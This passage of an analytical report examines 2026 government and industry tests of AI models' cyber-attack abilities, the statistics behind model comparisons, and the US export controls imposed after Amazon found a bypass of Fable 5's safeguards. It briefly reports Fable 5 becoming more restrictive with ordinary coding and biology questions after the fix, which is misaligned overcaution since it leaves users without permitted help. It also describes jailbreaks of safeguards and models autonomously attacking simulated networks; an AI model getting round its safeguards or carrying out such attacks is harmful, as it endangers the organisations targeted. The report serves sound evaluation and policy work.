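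The two gaps matter for different decisions. An official worried about models without safeguards needs to know how far behind open models are, whatever country they come from. To assess national competitiveness, an official should look at the best Chinese model, open or closed.

| Source | Comparison | Tests | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
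| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | General index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Two open models and earlier closed ones | Cyber | Open models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | One Chinese open model and American models | Five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag uses a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the former leader in at least 5% of the resampled datasets. This treats "no difference found" as "equal", a mistake discussed in the section on coding tests. Requiring the open model to have the higher score increases the estimated lag to six months.

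The average gap was eight points, which suggests an even longer lag. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So a briefing could accurately cite the same analysis for a lag of four months, six months or about eight. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

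The seven-month average for Chinese models comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis, whose data appear to end in December 2025. That analysis covers a different and much longer period than the figure for open models, so comparing the two doesn't show that Chinese models in general are three months further behind than open ones.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, where models try to attack simulated networks from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks.

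AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap on its cyber tests has narrowed. But the newer range is based on only two models, and V4 Pro falls outside it on the main simulated network, where it did worse than a model from seven months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, but it used external data about models in general, so comparing that range with the new one would hide most of the narrowing on cyber tasks.

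In July, both governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did not express the gap in months, but concluded that K3 was "significantly below" the most recent leading models on cyber tasks. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In the institutes' simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

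Those gaps are too large to be due to chance. K3's overall cyber rating is less certain, because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while other models' ratings are based on more tasks. The joint assessment is consistent with the three-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index, since a model can be close to the leaders in general and far behind them in cyber.

### Converting points to months

Epoch AI found that the leading score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This rate lets us convert a gap in points into time:

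$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

A gap of five points is then about 4.3 months, but that figure depends on the rate of progress. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the leading score rose by only six points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be ten months.

Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, when the leader, Claude Fable 5, was at 162.5. The gap of 5.2 points corresponds to about 4.4 months. But K3's 90% interval is 154.7 to 159.7, and Fable 5's is 159.3 to 165.8. If we treat the errors in the two scores as independent, the gap ranges from about one to nine points, or one to eight months. The errors are probably not independent, because both scores depend on many of the same benchmarks. Comparing the models within each resampled dataset, as Epoch AI does for open models, would probably give a narrower range.

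The rate is also uncertain, but that matters much less here. The lag would be 5.2 months at 12 points a year and 3.9 months at 16.

Another complication is that companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the same score. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three solutions, which give slightly different answers for K3:

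| Method | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Use the next leading model above K3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, released 5 March | 4.4 months |
| Use the next leading model below K3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5 February | 5.3 months |
| Use the trend line | The trend reached K3's score around 10 February | 5.1 months |

The first method tends to underestimate the lag and the second tends to overestimate it. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which seems right because they depend less on the timing of a single release. But for K3, the choice of method changes the estimated lag by less than a month, while the uncertainty in the scores could change it by several months.

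### The lag as preparation time

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives cyber defenders time to prepare. A company that offers a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. During the lag, defenders have access to the strongest closed models, while attackers can't yet run an equivalent without safeguards. AISI concludes that this period is short, and that organisations should follow existing British advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence.

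The argument is sound, but the lag is a weak basis for predicting when the window will close, because it measures the age of a model that open models have already matched. GLM-5.2 took four months to match Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made much larger jumps in April 2026. AISI warns that its results are not a prediction of whether open models will replicate those jumps. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open models would match the April models between August and November. K3's July results neither confirm nor rule this out.

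The finding also became broader in some coverage. Clark (2026) kept AISI's restriction to cyber in the headline of *Import AI 465*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and so competes with open ones. But Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions cyber only below the headline. AISI had said that its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. On Epoch AI's general index, open models' lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

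Even with a precise estimate of the lag, an official couldn't judge how dangerous open models are from that number alone. If closed models keep improving and the lag stays at five months, open models will keep improving too. K3 was well behind the leaders in July, yet it completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company networks if directed to and given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. But for a small company with weak security, K3's success in the simulation is more relevant than the number of months between K3 and the best American model.

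## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on British government cyber tests

In April 2026, three months before the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI ran the same simulated network attack with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts are far too few to tell which model was better, but GPT-5.5's two successes showed that a second company's model could complete the attack.

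### Security puzzles and a simulated company

The short cyber tasks that AISI used to compare open and closed models (see the previous section) are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to reach a hidden "flag". The suite had 95 challenges at four levels of difficulty when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI aims the lowest level at people like data analysts, who have technical skills but know little about security. The highest level typically requires more than ten years of security experience.

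AISI also simulates attacks on whole company networks. The simulation it has used most, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the steps into nine milestones, which show how far an unfinished attempt got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulation. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defended the network, and the test did not penalize actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

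The puzzles test single skills, while the simulation also tests whether a model can carry out a long plan. When a model stalls in the simulation, how far it got doesn't alone show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of the plan.

GPT-5.5's pass rate on expert puzzles was 71.4%, and Mythos Preview's was 68.6%. Both figures are consistent with 105 attempts (21 puzzles with five attempts each), which would mean 75 successes for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 10 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 15 in GPT-5.5's. The Decoder correctly described the gap as within the margin of error, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 "outperformed" Mythos on these tasks.

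The order of the two models depends on which AISI figure is used for Mythos Preview. AISI's April post reported 73% on expert puzzles, which would put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5. The later figure may come from a revised set of puzzles or new runs.

The easier puzzles can't show which model is better because both models solve nearly all of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

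AISI published two sets of results for each model on the simulated network. The May result for Mythos Preview comes from a newer checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved at a particular point in its development.

| Model | AISI's report | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
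| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

AISI doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's count rose from two to three. The extra success removed Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in the April results.

### What ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts, the usual formula for a confidence interval can give impossible results, such as a lower limit of about -5% for two successes, so the table uses exact intervals. For three successes, the lower limit is the true success rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

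Fisher's exact test compares two such counts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had five successes between them in 20 attempts. If the models were equally good, those five successes would be equally likely to fall on any five of the 20 attempts. The chance that exactly k of them would belong to GPT-5.5 is:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{5-k}}{\binom{20}{5}}$$

The p-value is the total probability of all splits no more likely than the observed one. Two and three is the most even split of five successes, so every possible split counts and p = 1.0.

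This gives no reason to rank either model first, but it doesn't show that they are equal either (see the section on coding tests). An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 44 points in Mythos Preview's, which is too wide to show equality within any useful margin.

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the early one in three of ten, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Another model would need at least nine successes in ten attempts to differ significantly from the early checkpoint. If two models had true success rates of 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would produce a significant difference only about one time in eight.

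Each model would need 40 to 50 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one would take about 300 attempts per model. AISI put the price of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so 300 runs would cost roughly $25,000 at that price. A government could afford this for an important decision, though the runs also take time. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that continues testing where estimates are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

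Even with more attempts, we would learn only how the models perform on this network, where a model that happens to be good at one difficult step has an advantage in every attempt.

The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of completed attacks. Kimi K3's one success in ten isn't significantly different from GPT-5.5's two. But K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the UK AISI / CAISI tests, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22. The steps aren't independent tests, however, because a model that gets stuck on one usually can't attempt the next.

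### Why the second model mattered

Before April, no model had completed the simulated attack. This alone is weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it seems, because Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model when AISI tested Mythos Preview, had only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time. Two other results also suggest a real jump. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. On the expert puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%, well below both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

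Mythos Preview's results had two possible explanations. Anthropic might have found something its competitors lacked, or general progress in AI might have reached the point where models could complete such attacks. If the second was right, other companies' models would soon complete them too.

GPT-5.5 did so within a month. The Decoder reports that AISI concluded these cyber abilities were a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and so were less likely to be a one-off breakthrough.

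An example shows why one more model could change the assessment so much. Suppose an official thought a one-off breakthrough at Anthropic and general progress were equally likely explanations. The official also gave a rival a 50% chance of matching Mythos Preview within a month if progress was general, but only a 10% chance if Anthropic had made a one-off breakthrough. After GPT-5.5's result, the odds would be five to one in favour of general progress. The percentages are invented, but the result would still shift the odds substantially as long as a quick match is much more likely under general progress.

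This argument requires only that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack at a rate well above zero, not that the two models are equal. Two successes are good evidence of that, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding at least twice in ten attempts.

AISI was more cautious about the speed of progress. In February it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, but AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. Two companies reached the same level at about the same time, so the ability wasn't unique to one of them, but that doesn't show how fast the next models will improve.

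The result also seemed to contradict Anthropic's estimate that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, which Axios reports Anthropic made when it announced Mythos Preview. Axios concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Whether Anthropic was wrong, and by how much, depends on which version of Mythos Preview we compare with GPT-5.5.

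### The tested checkpoint and the released model

AISI's April results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that on 7 April Anthropic gave a much stronger version to the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. People who said GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were therefore often right about the version AISI had tested, but not necessarily about the one Anthropic's partners were using.

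The newer checkpoint that AISI tested in May was the one Anthropic had given to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Besides completing The Last Ones six times, it completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower represents an attack on an industrial control system, and no other model had completed it. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test comparing the two checkpoints across both simulations gives p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a difference.

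Epoch AI used more evidence, combining about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were close to saturated, which hid much of the gap. Newer, harder tests of exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack) showed the gap more clearly.

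Epoch AI's central estimates put GPT-5.5 roughly four months of progress behind the version Anthropic gave to partners, but the intervals overlap, so that gap is uncertain. Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months looks somewhat too long if we use that version and badly wrong if we use the early checkpoint.

The lead may also not extend to finding flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for that skill, and earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. Exploit development probably matters more for judging the danger of an attack, but a company repairing its own code may care more about finding flaws.

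AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with a later version of the same model. The same problem affects newer models: AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI released the model, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A briefing that gives only a model's name leaves out which version the evaluator tested and whether customers can use it.

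### Safeguards and cost

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to anyone through ChatGPT and its API. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and OpenAI reserved a less restricted version for vetted cyber defenders.

An official can't tell from the models' ability scores which arrangement was safer, and AISI could not verify OpenAI's repair of the jailbreak described in the first section. The July comparison with Kimi K3 also measured only ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

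The two models also differed in cost. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost about $425. The security company XBOW tested how well both models found vulnerabilities and concluded that GPT-5.5, given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money.

XBOW reported its results as odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which are easy to misread. The Decoder gives odds of about 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. On a chart of these odds, Mythos Preview's bar is almost 50% taller, but the success rates are about 92% and 88%. The difference could still matter, because Mythos Preview missed roughly 30% fewer vulnerabilities.

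The gap between two and three successes in ten hardly matters for an attacker who can keep trying. At least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time with a 20% chance per attempt, and 97% of the time with a 30% chance. But in a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the security team and end the attack.

### A better-defended network

AISI said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and that it would build harder tests. On 1 December it published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

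Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A few attempts are enough to distinguish the models when the results are this one-sided. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, an exact test against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give p = 0.01.

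The success counts don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve them. That is right for the models' abilities under these test conditions, but the conditions also made the attack easier. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were off, as was a security feature common on Windows computers. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to alerts.

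The missing defenders matter because the newer models may be no better at avoiding detection. In September, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of individual skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation and Sol scored 85%, but on evasion Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also found that Astra failed in its attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the two evaluators used different tests and may mean different things by "hardened".

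Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, said the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

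Infosecurity Magazine also concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This is plausible, but the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, so they can't show whether OpenAI's current models are ahead of Anthropic's. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

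## June 2026: similar cyber scores, different treatment in Washington

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline. Ten days later OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the government raised no public objection. Yet GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities (85.6% against 83.8%). Axios reported both scores in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* and said it was unclear why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic was still fighting the controls.

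### From April to July

In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* contrasted Anthropic's restrictive approach to model releases with OpenAI's more open one (see the previous section). By June, Anthropic had adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI, offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
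|---|---|---|
| April | Gives Mythos Preview to selected partners | Releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| May | | Previews GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | |
| 12 June | Takes both models offline after the Commerce Department imposes export controls | |
| 22 June | | Releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 25 June | | The press reports that the government has asked it to limit GPT-5.6 |
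| 26 June | Gets approval to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The decision to impose controls took about a day. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m., and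 users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to the models in the United States or abroad. The letter didn't ban the models outright, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced a milder restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, though it said this shouldn't become the normal process. GPT-5.6 became generally available two weeks later, after CAISI tested it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* described the government as approving the release, but a White House official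 replied that the government neither requires nor grants such approval.

### What CyberGym measures

Axios mistakenly called CyberGym "an internal benchmark". Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley introduced it in the academic paper *CyberGym*, and several AI developers have since used it in their system cards. The scores in the Axios story are internal in the sense that each company tested its own model.

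The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability that developers have since repaired. Google's automated testing service discovered the vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. A model receives the program's code from before the repair and a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. It must produce an input that crashes the program.

The benchmark grades the answer by running the input on the program before and after the repair. The model succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, which is good evidence that the input triggered the right flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

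CyberGym mostly covers one kind of flaw, memory errors in C and C++ programs. It also covers only one stage of an attack, because a crash shows that a flaw exists but not that an attacker could use it to take control. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which also tests whether a model can discover and repair flaws.

The benchmark may be close to saturation. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22%, and a year later several models scored above 80%. Mythos 5 produced some kind of crash on 99.4% of tasks, so nearly all of its failures were crashes that didn't match the intended flaw. Some of those tasks may be impossible to solve as written. People who checked 300 of the task descriptions that had passed an automated filter judged 96% informative enough. If the other 4% are too vague, that share is more than twice the gap between the scores of Mythos 5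 and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Two companies, two tests

Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5 attempted each of the 1,507 tasks once, with its safeguards off. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, says the model's score comes from "single-model evaluations" but doesn't state the number of attempts, the harness or the token budget. Technology sites such as Neowin, in *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, nevertheless compared the two scores.

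The missing details could easily account for the gap. If a second attempt had let Mythos 5 solve one in nine of the tasks it failed, it would have matched the 85.6% score. Reasoning effort can make a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning.

Even under identical conditions, the 27-task gap would be weak evidence that GPT-5.5-Cyber is better. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in Mythos 5's favour to 4 points in GPT-5.5-Cyber's. A paired comparison, which matches the results task by task, could still show a significant difference if the models' results differed on fewer than about 190 tasks. But outsiders can't do one because both companies report only totals. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests, because 38%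 of the tasks come from ten projects.

A more serious problem is that the 83.8% doesn't describe Fable 5, the model that the public could use. Like Fable 5.2, Fable 5 hands blocked cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic says that the two perform almost identically on cyber tasks. It published no separate score for Fable 5. The comparison therefore involves at least four models:

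| Model | CyberGym score | Who could use it | Action by the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Vetted defenders | None in public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Vetted partners | Export controls |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | Anyone | None in public |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 78%, if it matches Opus 4.8 | Anyone | Export controls |

The US government placed controls on both of Anthropic's models but on neither of OpenAI's, regardless of their CyberGym scores or who could use them, so the scores alone can't explain the difference.

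The models differ much more on other tests. Anthropic had models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, in a simplified setting without some of the browser's defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, although they are less than six points apart on CyberGym. On ExploitBench, the browser test that Kimi K3 also took, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the possible steps towards a working attack and GPT-5.5 reached 34%. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they don't include GPT-5.5-Cyber. AISI also found Mythos 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 on expert cyber tasks.

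OpenAI's results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by less than four points on CyberGym but by more than 13 points (39.5% to 25.95%) on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks. An official who thought Mythos 5 was far more dangerous than GPT-5.5 could therefore have been right, even though the two models are only two points apart on CyberGym. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was also more dangerous than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

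### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by NewsTimes. Most accounts of the government's reasons come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), they said that Fable 5's safeguards had turned out weaker than Anthropic had suggested. One official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that the White House felt it had proof. Officials also described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and work with them on a fix.

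David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a similar account in public. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's response had led to the controls. So the government's case concerns both the flaw and Anthropic's reaction to it.

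Anthropic disputes both parts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. People close to the company told reporters that the first call gave a deadline but no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Everyone involved had a stake in the answer. The officials were defending their own decision, and Anthropic wanted its products back on sale shortly before a planned stock market listing. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments, which gives it a reason to want to be seen as careful.

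The two accounts agree that Amodei argued the bypass was not serious and that Anthropic had not withdrawn the models by the time the letter arrived. They disagree mainly about whether the company had enough time and information to do anything else.

### A weakness in the safeguards

Concern about safeguards would be a good explanation for the government treating Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5-Cyber. Their similar CyberGym scores wouldn't matter much in that case, because the benchmark doesn't test safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its filters were the main protection against misuse. GPT-5.5-Cyber is permissive by design, and OpenAI relies on vetting and monitoring its users, so a way around the filters would be a much bigger problem for Fable 5.

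It explains less convincingly why the government treated Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.5, which was also public. In April AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours (see the first section), and no export controls followed. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, which fits the government's claim that Anthropic's reaction was the deciding factor. AISI also made partial progress against Fable 5's safeguards before release, but warned that the time and effort its tests took can't be used to compare models.

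There is little outside evidence about how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it, but she got the report from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. None of these accounts describes what the NSA checked, so we can't compare its judgement with the others.

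According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A filter aimed at one technique can't guarantee that others will fail. Press accounts had said that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, which experts consider impossible at present. The government settled without such safeguards, so it either never insisted on them or dropped the demand.

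*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a newsletter whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that after the repair, users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive with ordinary coding and biology questions.

The bypass doesn't explain the controls on Mythos 5 well, because Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had most of what a bypass of Fable 5 could have given them. The Commerce Department may have included Mythos 5 simply because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.

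### Who had access

A separate concern about foreign access fits Mythos 5 much better. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

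Other reporting suggests that this concern existed before June. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, describe a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that the government had approved for access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in some reports denied any link, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the firm soon after the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

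The way the government eased the controls also suggests it had two different concerns. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but didn't address Fable 5. Mythos 5 returned first for users the government had approved, and Fable 5 returned once Anthropic had a new filter.

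But the government can't have objected to foreign access in general. On 22 June OpenAI announced that it had set up cyber partnerships over the previous month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. OpenAI doesn't say which of them could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the government was applying a consistent rule, it must have objected to particular recipients, or to being told about them late.

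### Marginal risk

Anthropic's strongest argument is about marginal risk (see the first section): attackers could have got the same outputs from models that were already available.

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. All eight other models Anthropic lists could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with Amazon's report could check it fairly easily.

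If the result is right, the outputs in the report added almost no risk. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a technique that works on an easy task might also work on a hard one. We can express the added risk roughly as:

$$\text{added ability} = p \times (s_{new} - s_{old})$$

Here s_new is the share of attack tasks the new model can do without safeguards, s_old is the share attackers can already do with existing tools, and p is the share of the extra ability that the bypass makes available.

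How much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do depends heavily on which test we use. If Opus 4.8 represents existing tools and a bypass makes 10% of Mythos 5's extra ability available, the bypass adds about 0.6 points on CyberGym, where the extra ability is 5.7 points, and about 8 points on the Firefox test, where it is 79.6. This is only a rough guide, since Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and not every task is equally dangerous.

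Testing the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't would provide the deciding evidence. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test. Officials who believed that the bypass opened the full model presumably thought that p was high. Neither side's public account establishes the value of p.

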